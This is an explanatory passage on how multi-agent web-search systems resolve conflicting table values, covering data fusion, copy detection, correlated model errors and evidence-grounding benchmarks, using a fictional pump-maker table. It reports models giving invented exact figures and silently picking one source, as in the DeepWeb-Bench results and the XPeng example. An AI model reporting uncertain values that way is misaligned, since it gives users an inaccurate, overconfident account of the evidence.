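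When agents update table cells in place, the last one to finish determines the value, even if an earlier agent had a better source. Later findings can also displace earlier ones within an agent's working text. Chen and colleagues describe an ordinary multi-agent system that searched for the ten richest people in each year from 2019 to 2024. It went through the years in order, gradually losing earlier findings as it added later ones, and failed to produce a valid table. A-MapReduce gave each year to a separate agent and got an item F1 of 79, though its row F1 was 58. Chen and colleagues chose this case as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often earlier findings get lost.

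### Two revenues for one firm

Suppose that the list of pump makers includes Tarnwick under both its names, and the two entries go to different sub-agents:

| | Sub-agent 2 | Sub-agent 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Firm | Tarnwick Pumps | Tarnwick Pumps Ltd |
| Revenue | 9.4 million | 11.2 million |
| Financial year | To March 2025 | To March 2026 |
| Source | Business newspaper's ranking | Accounts filed with the company register |

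Each sub-agent returns only the name and the number, because the schema has no column for the year. The lead agent recognises that the two names belong to one firm and deletes the second row. The final table lists Tarnwick's latest annual revenue as 9.4 million, and the purchasing manager rules the firm out because that is below 10 million.

This table would pass the checks on form and completeness because it has 40 rows, no blanks and a plausible number in the cell. It would also pass a check for citation support, unless that check covered the year, because the newspaper does give 9.4 million. Neither page contains an error. This is an agent error, since the system put one year's figure into a column for a later year.

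Other simple rules aren't much better. Keeping the value that arrives last gives 11.2 million only if sub-agent 4 finishes second. Averaging gives 10.3 million, which isn't the revenue for either year. Keeping the larger value works here but would fail for a firm whose revenue had fallen.

If each value were labelled with its financial year, the lead agent could detect that they don't conflict and choose the more recent one. If both were for the year to March 2026, they would conflict, and the cell should be marked "disputed" until somebody has compared the sources.

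SearchOS would handle this only partly. Its standard record has no separate field for the financial year, so it would probably treat the two figures as a conflict even though both are true. It would keep both, which is better than silently deleting one, but its rule for choosing the main value doesn't explicitly select the latest year.

The lead agent noticed two values only because the firm was on the list twice. A system could create this overlap on purpose by giving the whole revenue column to a second set of agents. This would add 40 lookups, or 20% more work for the table. *WIDESEEK-R1* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar check used in preparing training data. Gemini answers each request twice, and the researchers discard the result if fewer than 90% of the cells match. But two answers from one model can repeat the same mistake or come from the same false page, and a 200-cell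 table could pass with 20 mismatched cells.

### What each cell should carry

The lead agent can compare values properly only if the sub-agents pass on more than the values themselves. For Tarnwick's revenue, a full record might look like this:

| Field | Example | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier of the firm | Company register number | Recognising one firm under two names |
| Value as printed | 11,200, in thousands of euros | Finding a mistake in the conversion |
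| Converted value | 11.2 million euros | Sorting and adding up the column |
| Period | Year to March 2026 | Telling a conflict from a difference in years |
| Definition | The firm alone, without its parent group | Comparing like with like |
| Source and passage | Address of the accounts, and the line with the revenue | Checking citation support |
| Type of source | Filed accounts | Applying a ranking of sources |
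| Dates | Published August 2026, read December 2026 | Finding outdated values |
| Origin given on the page | None, because the firm's own accounts are the original | Finding pages that copied one another |
| Values not chosen | 9.4 million, year to March 2025, newspaper ranking | Reviewing the choice |
| Status | Filled, disputed or not available | Deciding what to check |
| Sub-agent | Number 4 | Checking its other nine firms if this value proves wrong |

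The purchasing manager doesn't need to see all this, so the system can keep it in a second file, linked to the main table by row and column. For 200 cells, that is 2,400 entries. The sub-agents would already have most of them when they accept a value, and recovering them later is much harder, especially if the page has changed.

If a product doesn't keep such records, the manager can ask for some of the fields as extra columns. Adding them for every attribute would make the table very wide, and agents do worse on wide tables. Wrong revenues are by far the most expensive errors, so the manager could ask for the financial year, currency and source address for revenue alone. This adds 120 cells, and would have shown that Tarnwick's revenue figure of 9.4 million was a year old.

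## Comparing several sources by vote

A system that keeps every value it finds for a cell can compare them, and the simplest way to do so is a vote. Suppose the purchasing manager wants to know whether a firm has at least 10 million in revenue, and three sources each imply yes or no. If each source is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

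$$0.8^3 + 3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2 = 0.896$$

If five independent sources are each right 80% of the time, the majority is right 94.2% of the time. But if two of three sources copy each other, they always agree and form the majority. The third source then makes no difference, and the vote is right 80% of the time, the same as a single source.

Voting also helps only if each source is right more often than wrong. If each is right 40% of the time, a vote among three is right 35.2% of the time and a vote among five 31.7%, so adding sources makes the result worse.

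Even when the assumptions hold, a vote may not be accurate enough. The tolerable error rate for revenue was 0.25%. If each source is right 80% of the time, a majority vote needs at least 19 independent sources to reach that rate, and few pump makers have 19 pages that state their revenue.

Agreement between sources is stronger evidence when there are many possible wrong values. If two independent sources, each right 80% of the time, agree on a yes-or-no value, they are right 94.1% of the time. If they agree on a founding year, and there are 100 equally likely false years, they are right 99.94% of the time. Real errors are less evenly spread, though. Two directories can independently give the year of incorporation instead of the founding year, or use 1900 for every old firm.

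### How data fusion weights sources

Database researchers studied this problem well before language models could search the web. They call it data fusion, or truth discovery. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2015), in *Data Fusion*, explain it with five sources that list the employers of five computer scientists:

| Researcher | Source A | Source B | Source C | Source D | Source E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
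| Stonebraker | MIT | Berkeley | MIT | MIT | Microsoft |
| Dewitt | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Wisconsin | Wisconsin | Wisconsin |
| Bernstein | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research |
| Carey | UC Irvine | AT&T | BEA | BEA | BEA |
| Halevy | Google | Google | Washington | Washington | Washington |

Only source A is right about all five researchers. D and E copied from C, and E added a mistake about Stonebraker. A vote among A, B and C gets four researchers right and has a three-way tie for Carey. Adding D and E makes the vote wrong about Dewitt, Carey and Halevy.

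One remedy is to give accurate sources more weight. If a source is right with probability $a$, and each cell has $n$ equally likely false values, its weight is

$$w = \frac{n \times a}{1 - a}$$

When several independent sources give the same value, their weights multiply. Taking logarithms turns this into an ordinary weighted vote. Dong and colleagues assume five false values and accuracies of 0.97 for A, 0.6 for B and 0.4 for C, which gives weights of about 162, 7.5 and 3.3. The three possible values for Carey that no source listed have a weight of 1 each. The probability that UC Irvine is right is therefore $162 / (162 + 7.5 + 3.3 + 3)$, or 92%, which breaks the tie.

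Nobody knows in advance how accurate each source is. The program has to estimate this from the values it has selected as correct, but it also needs the estimates to select those values. The usual solution is to start with equal weights, take a vote, score each source against the winning values, adjust the weights, and repeat until the results stop changing.

With all five sources, this goes badly wrong. In the first round, C and D match all five winning values, E matches four, A two and B one. A, the only source without a mistake, scores 40%, and the second round gives even more weight to C and its copiers. Dong and colleagues therefore start looking for copying in the first round.

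### How shared mistakes reveal copying

Two good sources often agree because both are right. They are much less likely to give the same false value by chance, so a shared mistake is stronger evidence of copying than a shared correct value.

For two independent sources with accuracies $a_1$ and $a_2$, the probability of sharing the true value is $a_1 a_2$, and the probability of sharing a false one is $(1-a_1)(1-a_2)/n$. If the second source copies a fraction $c$ of its values from the first, these become

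$$c\,a_1 + (1-c)\,a_1 a_2 \quad \text{and} \quad c\,(1-a_1) + (1-c)\,\frac{(1-a_1)(1-a_2)}{n}$$

C and D each have two of the five values right, so their accuracy is 0.4. If a copier takes 80% of its values from the other source, copying makes a shared true value 2.2 times as likely and a shared false value 6.9 times as likely. C and D share two true values and three false ones, so multiplying the five factors gives odds of about 1,570 to 1 in favour of copying, if copying and independence were equally likely to begin with. A and B share three true values and no false ones, and Dong and colleagues calculate a 92% chance that they are independent.

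The difference between shared true and shared false values as evidence of copying is greater for founding years. If two directories are each right 80% of the time and there are 100 plausible false years, agreeing on a true year multiplies the odds of copying by only 1.2, while agreeing on a false year multiplies them by 400. But the directories might also share a definition of founding, such as the date of incorporation, which would give them many of the same false years without copying.

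Once the program suspects copying, it counts only the share of a copier's vote that is probably independent. C counts as a full vote, D as about 0.2 and E as about 0.04, so the three together have 1.24 votes instead of 3. A and B agree on Dewitt and Halevy, so they now outvote the other three and both entries are corrected. For Carey, BEA would still lead by 1.24 to 1 until the program also takes the sources' accuracy into account.

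This worked example uses the true accuracies, but the full method, AccuCopy, must estimate accuracy, copying and the true values together. Dong and colleagues tested it on the author lists that 877 online bookshops gave for 1,263 computer-science books. They compared the results for 100 books with the names on the covers. A simple vote got 71% of the author lists right, weighting by accuracy got 79%, and discounting copies got 83%. Combining both adjustments and allowing for similar spellings got 89%.

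Ten shops each had more than ten likely copiers, but a vote among those ten was right for only 58% of the books. How often a directory is copied is therefore a poor guide to whether to trust it.

### Stock prices and flight times

Li, Dong and colleagues (2015), in *Truth Finding on the Deep Web*, tested these methods on two subjects where they expected clean data. They collected 16 facts about each of 1,000 stocks every weekday in July 2011, and six facts about each of 1,200 flights every day that December. These are the results for one day of each:

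| | Stocks | Flights |
|---|---|---|
| Websites | 55 | 38 |
| Facts with more than one value | 83% | 39% |
| Average accuracy of a website | 86% | 80% |
| Correct by simple vote | 90.8% | 86.4% |
| Correct by simple vote, without known copiers | 92.3% | 92.7% |
| Correct by AccuCopy | 89.2% | 94.3% |
| Correct by the best automatic method | 93.0% | 94.3% |

The researchers had already ignored small differences, such as times within ten minutes of each other. One stock website had stopped updating in June, and excluding it lowers the share of stock facts with conflicting values to 63%.

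One study examined 25 conflicts between sources in stock data and 25 in flight data. Nearly half of the stock conflicts came from different definitions, such as giving a dividend for a quarter instead of a year, and about a third came from outdated values. More than half of the flight conflicts seemed to be plain mistakes. Voting can correct scattered mistakes, but when sources use different definitions, it only shows which definition is more common.

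Copying was more harmful for flights than for stocks. One group of four flight websites gave identical data that was only 53% accurate, while the largest group of stock websites shared data that was 92% accurate. Keeping only one site from each known group cut the vote's errors almost in half for flights but made little difference for stocks. The researchers identified these groups by visible signs, such as a partner's logo or a search form embedded from another site.

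Automatic copy detection had mixed results. On flight data, AccuCopy did better than removing the known copiers. On stock data, it did worse than a simple vote because it treated numbers very close to the truth as false, which made two websites that had rounded a figure the same way look like copiers. The same problem could easily occur with a column of revenues.

Even the best method leaves errors that counting can't fix. Li and colleagues examined 20 of its errors on flights. Knowing exactly how accurate each website was would have corrected ten of them, and knowing which websites copied from others would have corrected another two. In seven of the remaining eight, more than half of the websites gave the same false value, while the airline's own site was in the minority.

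The size of the majority matters too. When more than half of the websites agreed on a fact about a stock, they were right 98% of the time. For flights, they were right 88% of the time, but only half the time when the majority was 50% to 60% of the websites. A table should mark a cell "disputed" when the majority is that narrow.

More sources didn't always help, either. When the researchers added websites in order from most to least useful, most methods reached their best result with five stock websites or nine flight websites, then got worse. A single stock website could match the best automatic method, but the researchers needed the right answers to identify it. They took those answers from a vote among five popular financial sites, so an error that most of the five shared would have counted as correct.

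### Language models as fusion methods

A language model can also resolve conflicts by reading all the values and choosing among them. Kucuk, Paton and colleagues (2026), in *Single and Multi Truth Data Fusion using Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4o-mini the conflicting values and asked for the right ones, without any web search. They used the bookshop and flight data from the earlier studies, plus a collection of film directors from 15 websites. The table gives F1 scores out of 100:

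| Data | Majority vote | Best of four older methods | GPT-4o-mini with its best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books | 57.7 | 69.6 | 78.2 |
| Films | 58.3 | 79.6 | 81.7 |
| Flights | 78.7 | 82.1 | 91.2 |

The model did best on all three, but the comparison favours it in several ways. A majority vote returns only one value, so it does badly on books with several authors. It also counts the same flight time as two values if two websites write it differently, while the model can recognise them as the same. None of the four older methods in the comparison detects copying, although AccuCopy, which does, had done well on the flight data.

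The researchers also chose the prompt that scored best on the same data, and the choice of prompt greatly affected the score. When the prompt for the books used general words such as "entity" and "source" instead of "book" and "seller", the model's F1 score was at most 53.1, lower than that of a majority vote.

Larger models weren't reliably better. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest score on books, at 79.8, but only 33.6 on flights, because it returned few of the correct values. Kucuk and colleagues don't explain why. The prompt had been chosen for GPT-4o-mini, and the limit of 256 tokens (roughly 200 words) per answer may have cut some answers short.

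A model might do well on such data by remembering the facts. To test this, the researchers replaced each flight number with a meaningless label, and the best F1 score fell only from 91.2 to 90.5. The model apparently relied mainly on the pattern of values it was given, roughly as a voting method does.

An agent that compares sources by vote may count copies of a claim as separate votes. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 models pairs of conflicting claims about invented people, places and organisations, each with an invented source. The models generally preferred government agencies and newspapers to individuals and social media users, but repeating the claim from the less credible source could reverse that preference. Even when the models could say that the question had no answer, most of them usually chose one of the two claims without good grounds.

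Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, found a similar effect with news reports. They asked four models whether claims about invented people were true. Phi-4, a fairly small Microsoft model, accepted 21% of the false claims after reading one report and 90% after reading the same text from three outlets. The effect varied between models. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 93% after a single report, which left little room for copies to raise the rate.

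### Why several agents are not several sources

A manager who doubts a cell could ask the same agent again, or ask four other agents. All five agents may read the same trade directory and return 1987 for Tarnwick, so their agreement is not necessarily agreement among five sources.

Having several agents read the same pages and vote helps mainly against the agents' own errors. Suppose that 5% of pages have a false value and that each agent independently misreads 5% of pages. One agent then gets about 9.8% of cells wrong. A majority vote of three agents cuts the misreadings to 0.7%, but the false pages remain, so 5.7% of cells are still wrong, and adding more agents can't bring the error rate below 5%.

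Agent errors aren't fully independent either. For *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) collected 265,000 answers by asking models each question 50 times. On a set of hard science questions, the models were highly consistent in 77% of cases, and the answer was wrong in 48% of those cases.

Using models from different companies helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven model families judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether the second follows from the first. If the errors of $k$ judges have an average correlation of $\phi$ (0 for independent errors, 1 for identical ones), the number of independent votes they are worth is

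$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\phi}$$

The average correlation on the main set of questions was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to $9 / (1 + 8 \times 0.391)$, or 2.2, independent votes. Adding more equally correlated judges couldn't raise the total above $1/0.391$, or about 2.6.

The panel of nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, while the best single judge scored 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have scored about 94%. Kohli tried established ways of weighting the judges, but they closed at most 11% of this gap, even with the right answers available. When all nine judges agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. Some of the "errors" may be fair disagreements, since the label counted as correct was the one most of 100 people had chosen.

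Better models may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models and found that the more accurate ones were more likely to make the same mistakes as each other. Two models with no publicly known connection gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

Voting also has an upper limit on accuracy, because it cannot produce the right answer when every model is wrong. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) found that every model was wrong on 5.2% of open-ended mathematics problems, so a vote could be right on at most 94.8% of them. The 5.2% rate was more than twice what a statistical model of the correlations between the models predicted. Combining models rarely beat using the best single one.

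One might hope that data fusion could identify the groups of similar agents and discount them. Berti-Equille (2026), in *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?*, tried this with 13 agents built on five base models. The largest group, six agents on Llama 3.2, was also the weakest, with each right less than half the time on a test of general knowledge. The four agents on Qwen 2.5 were right 76% to 83% of the time. The table shows how often different methods found the right answer:

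| Method | Correct |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 62.4% |
| Dawid–Skene, a standard way to weight voters by estimated accuracy | 50.0% |
| One vote shared among all agents with the same base model | 71.6% |
| Best single agent, chosen using 80 questions with known answers | 82.3% |

Dawid–Skene did worse than a simple vote for the same reason as in the five-source example. It counted the six Llama agents' agreement as evidence of accuracy and followed their most common answer on 98.8% of questions. The same method beat the simple vote on simulated agents with independent errors, so the shared errors caused its worse result.

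Detecting copies by their shared mistakes also failed when the similar agents were in the majority. The program then used their answers as its estimate of the truth, so it couldn't identify the mistakes they shared. Grouping the agents by base model avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on their answers.

But discounting a group makes the result less accurate if the group is right. When Berti-Equille selected smaller sets of agents in which the largest group was also the most accurate, giving each group one vote to share usually did worse than a majority vote. The answers alone didn't reliably show whether the largest group was the most accurate. Using 20 questions with known answers to choose the best single agent beat every voting method on three of the four tests. On the fourth, nearly all the agents were right anyway.

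These agents answered multiple-choice questions, mostly from memory. Agents that search the web may have less in common if they find different pages, or more if one search engine sends them all to the same directory.

### Which columns suit a vote

Data fusion works best when many sources cover many of the same items. The stock websites gave about 36 values for each fact, the flight websites about 12, and the bookshops about 19 author lists per book. A small pump maker's founding year might appear on only three or four pages, and some of those may be copied from others.

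With so few values, a program can't estimate accuracy or detect copying well. If a directory covers ten of the 40 firms and has eight of their founding years right, its true accuracy could be from about 50% to nearly 100%. Detecting copying also requires sources that cover the same items, and among the 877 bookshops, fewer than 1% of pairs had at least ten books in common.

According to *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2015), most of these methods also assume that a source is about equally reliable for every item and that each item has exactly one true value. They usually start by giving all sources equal weight, so they depend on most sources being reasonably good. Copiers of an accurate source are hard to detect because they share few false values with it.

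For the pump table, the columns differ a good deal in how well they meet these conditions:

| Column | Is a vote useful? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Founding year | Often | It doesn't change, and several directories may cover the same firms, but they may define "founded" differently |
| Head office | Often | Most firms have one, but "Leeds" and "West Yorkshire" should count as compatible answers |
| Number of employees | Sometimes | Figures differ by date and definition, so exact matches are rare |
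| Annual revenue | Rarely | Most pages take it from one set of accounts, and some give an older year or the parent group's figure |
| Chief executive | Rarely | After a change, most pages still have the previous name |

Suppose a firm appointed a new chief executive in October, and by December two pages have the new name while eight still have the old one. A vote returns the old name by eight to two. This can happen without any copying, since all eight pages may have been independent and correct when they were written. The agent should compare the dates first and count only pages dated after the latest reported change.

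Columns where a cell can have several true values need another method. If a firm has two joint chief executives and most pages name only one of them, a vote for a single name will always leave the other out. In the bookshop data, missing authors were by far the most common error in the simple vote, affecting 23 of the 100 books. It is better to treat each name as a separate yes-or-no question, because the cell can then include both people. But a page may name one person without implying that there is no other, so the agent shouldn't count the omission as a full vote against the second name.

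## Testing whether sources are independent and reporting disagreement

Suppose five web pages list Tarnwick Pumps as having 90 employees. A vote would count them as five sources, but all five may have taken the figure from one press release. The press release would then be their evidence root, the original document or observation behind a value. Their agreement would be false corroboration, because repeating the press release's figure adds no evidence for it.

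This kind of copying is common in the news. Metales and colleagues searched 200,000 English-language articles for near-identical text and found a match at another outlet for 18.9% of them. The true share is probably higher, since they sampled only about 28% of the archive and would have missed many pairs. They labelled 150 of the matches, and 123 were real copies or had a common source. Those 123 included 52 pairs of news agency stories, 40 pairs shared between papers with the same owner, and 8 reprints of a press release.

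Software that compares wording finds only some copies. The program that Metales and colleagues used linked 92% of lightly edited reprints to the original, but none of the 200 articles that a language model had reworded. Another test, which looks for names, dates and numbers that the earlier article lacks, caught 91% of the reworded articles. It caught only 17% of the articles that journalists had written themselves from a shared source, because journalists usually add details.

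Copies can also keep an agent from finding the root. In *EchoSpec*, Yang, Zeng and Li (2026) added eight reworded copies of a false claim to a collection of 21 million Wikipedia passages and left the passage with the right answer in place. Across 12 fairly small models and agents, 58% to 73% of the previously right answers switched to the false one.

In the three agents examined more closely, the copies filled the top search results and the agents stopped early. With one copy, the agents reached the true passage in 53% to 72% of runs, but with eight they reached it in only 20% to 31%. When they reached it, they gave the false answer 25% to 34% of the time, compared with 70% to 85% when they didn't. So an agent has to search for the original as well as sort the pages it has already collected.

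### Six layers of evidence

*Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (Zhao, Hao and colleagues, October 2026) presents a test for false corroboration. In Cross-Source Evidence Grounding (CSEG), a language model acts as a judge and reads the question, the pages that the agent retrieved, and the answer with its citations. It then goes through six layers in order and stops at the first failure. The answer's label is the number of the layer it failed, or 7 if it passed all six.

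| Layer | What the answer needs | A headcount that fails here |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Citation | The main claim cites an existing page on the subject | 90, with no citation |
| 2. Several sources | At least two cited pages support the claim | 90, citing only a newspaper |
| 3. Separate roots | The cited pages lead back to at least two evidence roots | 90, citing a newspaper and a directory that both used the press release |
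| 4. Conflict noticed | If the retrieved pages disagree, the answer mentions it | 90, although another retrieved page gives 62 |
| 5. Conflict attributed | The answer names which source supports which value | "Sources differ, but probably 90" |
| 6. Conflict weighed | The answer chooses by authority, date and consistency, or explains why it can't | 90, preferring an old blog post to recent accounts |

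If the pages agree, layer 5 instead tests whether the answer matches what they support, and layer 6 doesn't apply. An answer of "90 employees" would fail if the pages gave the figure as 90 "including agency workers". An answer that adds needless doubt to a well-supported value would also fail.

For layer 3, the judge groups the cited pages by root. Reposts and paraphrases share a root with the original, and so do two pages from one organisation or two searches of one dataset. Signs of a shared root include matching phrases, an identical unusual number, and attributions such as "according to the company". Separate interviews or measurements count as separate roots, even if they are about the same event. A page that only summarises other pages has no root of its own. Zhao and colleagues found that counting websites instead of roots was useless, because nearly every answer passed.

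In layer 6, an answer can pass without a single chosen value if it states that the evidence doesn't settle the matter and lists what is missing. A cell marked "disputed" can therefore receive the top label.

*LaunderBench* (2026) distinguishes testimony, which comes from someone who established the fact directly, from hearsay, which has passed through someone who didn't. Under its rules, testimony justifies only an attributed claim, such as "the firm reports 90 employees", and hearsay needs a hedge. Hearsay doesn't become independent evidence when it is repeated or when pages cite one another in a circle.

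### The audit of 256 answers

Zhao and colleagues applied the six layers to 256 answers from Yuanbao, a search assistant made by the Chinese company Tencent. All 256 had already passed the service's own check for correctness.

| Result | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No valid citation | 23 | 9.0% |
| Only one source | 4 | 1.6% |
| Several addresses, one evidence root | 85 | 33.2% |
| Conflict not noticed | 32 | 12.5% |
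| Conflict noticed but not attributed | 16 | 6.3% |
| Agreeing sources combined badly | 9 | 3.5% |
| Evidence weighed badly | 2 | 0.8% |
| Passed every layer | 85 | 33.2% |

False corroboration, where the pages cited for an answer all trace back to one original source, was by far the most common failure. It occurred in 37% of the 229 answers that cited at least two supporting pages.

Conflicts were rarer, but the assistant handled most of them badly. Of the 54 answers that reached layer 4 and had conflicting pages, 32 didn't mention the conflict and only five passed every later layer. The assistant may have missed more conflicts, because the judge didn't check for them in answers that had failed an earlier layer.

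The audit shows that a user who counts citations will often overestimate the evidence. Its figures aren't error rates, because every answer had passed the answer check and the single root was presumably right in these cases. For the same reason, the audit can't show whether answers with one root are wrong more often than answers with two. The data comes from one service and is mostly in Chinese, so the rate for other agents could be quite different.

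### Training a model to judge evidence

The audit had too few answers in the later layers to test a judge, so Zhao and colleagues built a benchmark that covers every layer. They started with real questions and the retrieved pages from Yuanbao. They added documents where a set of pages lacked the needed conflict or second root, and rewrote each answer to fail at a chosen layer or pass every layer.

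They made 1,856 examples this way, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's judgment matched the intended result for 1,718. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 then judged these again, and human experts discarded another 558, which left 1,160.

The researchers also had to remove clues that would let a judge guess the label. At first, a simple rule based on date format, clean text and short length could pick out 90.5% of the added documents with no false alarms. About 81% of the early examples that failed at layer 6 used emphatic wording, so a judge could have learned to react to tone instead of evidence.

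Qwen3-4B, a small open model, labelled 38.3% of the benchmark correctly before training and 83.9% after training on separate examples. The best model in the comparison without this training, GLM-5.3-Flash, reached 86.6% with 80 times as many parameters. The trained model was weakest at judging whether an answer had combined agreeing sources properly, a task that includes catching mistakes of scope like the one in the agency workers example.

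A small judge needs little enough compute to serve as a reward model, which scores another model's answers during training. Zhao and colleagues used theirs to train Qwen3-8B, which they tested on 512 questions before and after the training. Qwen3-8B couldn't search again, so it could only make better use of the same pages. The mean label that Gemini 3.1 Pro gave its answers rose from 2.83 to 4.19, and the share of answers labeled 5 or higher rose from 19.1% to 40.2%.

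Much of that gain came from more answers citing sources at all. The number of answers without a valid citation fell from 186 to 20. If the answers with a valid citation had kept their old average label of 3.9, this alone would have raised the mean to about 3.8. The number of answers with a single root rose from 123 to 172 because many more answers reached layer 3. Among the answers that reached it, the share with a single root fell from 43% to 35%. That improvement is smaller than the rise in the mean suggests. Some sets of pages had only one root, so no honest answer based on them could score above 3.

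These scores don't measure whether an answer is true, because the reward model was never given a reference answer and the labels depend only on how the answer relates to the retrieved pages. If two directories independently looked up the year Tarnwick incorporated, an answer that gave that year as the founding year could get a 7. An answer that gave the correct revenue but cited only the filed accounts would get a 2, although few sources for revenue are better. Zhao and colleagues therefore recommend using CSEG alongside a check of the answer itself.

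### Rating independence instead of counting roots

*AutoVerifier* (Du, Dinh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that rates each source's independence as high, medium or low, based on shared authors, shared employers and how closely the sources cite one another. The system gives closely linked sources less weight. If two sources conflict, it also looks for the cause, such as a difference in methods or test conditions.

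The system was tried on a paper which claimed that a quantum computer had solved certain optimisation problems faster than conventional software. It found four supporting papers, but each had at least four authors in common with the original paper. All six of the original authors worked for the company that sells the method. Both independent evaluations that tested the claim contradicted it. The system rated one of them only medium because it came from a competitor.

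Part of the disagreement was about what counts as running time. The company's paper reported total times between 0.2 and 2.2 seconds, but left out about two seconds of preparation for the quantum computer. Including the preparation would remove most of the advantage.

A graded rating is useful when sources are partly connected, such as two papers with one author in common. But Du and colleagues report only a single case study and didn't measure how often the ratings are right. The method also relies on author lists and citations, which many web pages about pump makers don't have. For those pages, the system would need other evidence, such as a shared owner or an identical mistake.

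### How agents report disagreement

*DeepWeb-Bench*, from May 2026, tests whether agents report conflicts and missing values in a table. Each of its 100 tasks is a table with eight rows and eight columns, for 6,400 cells in total. One table compares eight Chinese electric car makers. Only one column in each table is for values that a document may state directly. The others require calculations, projections, or a judgement about whether the evidence supports an answer.

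Each reference answer is marked as consistent, divergent or single. The answers draw on an average of 3.2 web addresses per cell, but only 2.4 independent publishers. The number of original sources could be lower still, because two publishers can use the same press release.

The scoring gives agents a reason to admit doubt:

| Reference answer | Full marks | Half marks | No marks |
|---|---|---|---|
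| Precise value | A value within the tolerance, usually 10% | Right direction, but outside the tolerance | Wrong direction |
| Range | A range that covers at least 80% of the reference range, with a method | A smaller overlap, or no method | A single number |
| "Not available" | "Not available", with a reason | A wide range, with a method | Any precise value |

Three models searched similar sources to fill in a table cell for a profit margin that Qualcomm doesn't publish. Claude Opus 4.7 answered "not available" with a reason and got full marks. DeepSeek V4 Flash estimated 40% to 55%, explained its method and got half marks. Qwen 3.6 Plus entered 52.3% from a blog post and got no marks.

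Two annotators sorted 500 failed cells by cause:

| Cause of failure | Four best models | Other five models |
|---|---|---|
| Invented precision: an exact value where the evidence supports only a range or none | 22% | 38% |
| Silent choice of one source | 18% | 14% |
| Incomplete calculation | 31% | 24% |
| Drift from the scope of the question | 15% | 12% |
| Failure to find an available source | 14% | 12% |

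Invented precision and silent choices both hide uncertainty from the reader. Together they made up 40% of the failures in the stronger models and 52% in the others, even though every model was instructed to give a range or "not available" where appropriate. Better searching would have prevented relatively few of the failures.

The figures are shares of failures, so the weaker models' larger share of invented precision leaves a smaller share for the other causes. Their lower share of silent choices therefore doesn't mean that they handled conflicts better.

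An agent can choose between conflicting sources without reporting the disagreement, as MiniMax M2.7 did when filling in a table cell about the carmaker XPeng. The question was how much XPeng's average selling price had changed over a year. Two authoritative sources reported different prices because they defined the market segment differently, so the reference answer was a fall of between 3% and 8%. MiniMax M2.7 found both sources but entered only the higher value, as an exact figure, and scored zero.

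Both sources may have been right. If the question had specified one of the two definitions, the cell could have had a single right answer. A purchasing manager can avoid many disputed cells this way, for example by asking for "employees of the firm itself, without its parent group, at the end of the latest financial year" instead of "number of employees".

### A procedure for one cell

These ideas can be combined into a procedure for filling a cell, though there seems to be no published test of the whole sequence:

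1. Trace each page to its root. Follow its links and attributions, and search for the original of any distinctive phrase or number. A page with no traceable source doesn't count as a separate root.
2. Count the roots behind each value, not the pages.
3. Check that each root's date and definition match the column, and set aside any that don't.
4. If the remaining values conflict, see whether a more authoritative or more recent source settles the matter. Then enter a value, a range, "disputed" or "not available", and keep the rejected values in the record.

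For Tarnwick's headcount, suppose that the agent finds these five pages:

| Page | Where its figure of 90 comes from |
|---|---|
| The firm's press release, March 2024 | The firm's own count: "90 people across the Tarnwick group" |
| Local newspaper, the same week | "According to the company" |
| Trade magazine | The same quotation from the chief executive as in the press release |
| Trade directory | A link to the newspaper |
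| AI-written profile | No source, but the same phrase, "across the Tarnwick group" |

The figure on all five pages comes from a single source. The manager asked for the latest headcount of the firm alone, and this figure has the wrong date and definition, so none of the pages gives the right value.

The agent then looks for another root source and finds the filed accounts for the year to March 2026, which give 62 employees for the firm alone. It enters 62, although a majority vote across the sources would have chosen 90 by five to one. The accounts don't contradict the press release, because the two figures cover different years and different sets of people.

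With slightly different evidence, the entry would change:

| Evidence | Entry |
|---|---|
| Only the press release, but recent and for the firm alone | 90, marked "one source: the firm" |
| Only the press release, for the whole group in 2024 | "Not available", with the group's figure in a note |
| A recent press release and a trade association's survey, both for the firm alone, with 90 and 86 | 86–90 |
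| The same two sources, with 90 and 62 | "Disputed: 62 or 90" |

### What caution costs

A stricter rule would leave a cell blank unless its value came from two separate original sources. Metales and colleagues tested a rule of this kind in a simulated stream of news. When half of the true claims came from a single source, the rule accepted only 50% of all true claims. It also accepted 57% of the false claims that had ten copies, because the copy detector sometimes missed a copy and the rule counted it as a second source.

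If 120 of the 200 cells in the pump table had only one root, the same rule would leave those cells blank. The manager would need 60 hours to look them up, at half an hour each. Many of the blanks would be revenues that the agent could have copied correctly from filed accounts. It makes more sense to require a second root only where the first source isn't good enough for the column.

Removing the copies excluded far fewer true claims than requiring two sources did. When Metales and colleagues showed a model one report from each group of copies instead of all of them, the share of copied false claims it accepted fell by 10 to 24 percentage points, while the share of true claims it accepted fell by at most 4.2 points.

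Just telling a model about the copies is less reliable. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 64% of false claims from a single report, but when it received three copies with a note that they were reprints of one story, it rejected every claim, true or false. The note had little effect on Phi-4. Schuster and colleagues added an instruction to consider the sources' credibility and any repetition. In one family of models, this weakened the effect of repetition but didn't fully restore the preference for credible sources.

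Agents are also poor at choosing which cells to leave blank. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026), six models correctly declined 89% to 99% of unanswerable questions when all the evidence they retrieved was negative. They declined only 16% to 20% when it was all positive, meaning it seemed to support an answer. Several copies of an unsupported headcount could easily lead an agent to fill in a cell it should leave blank.

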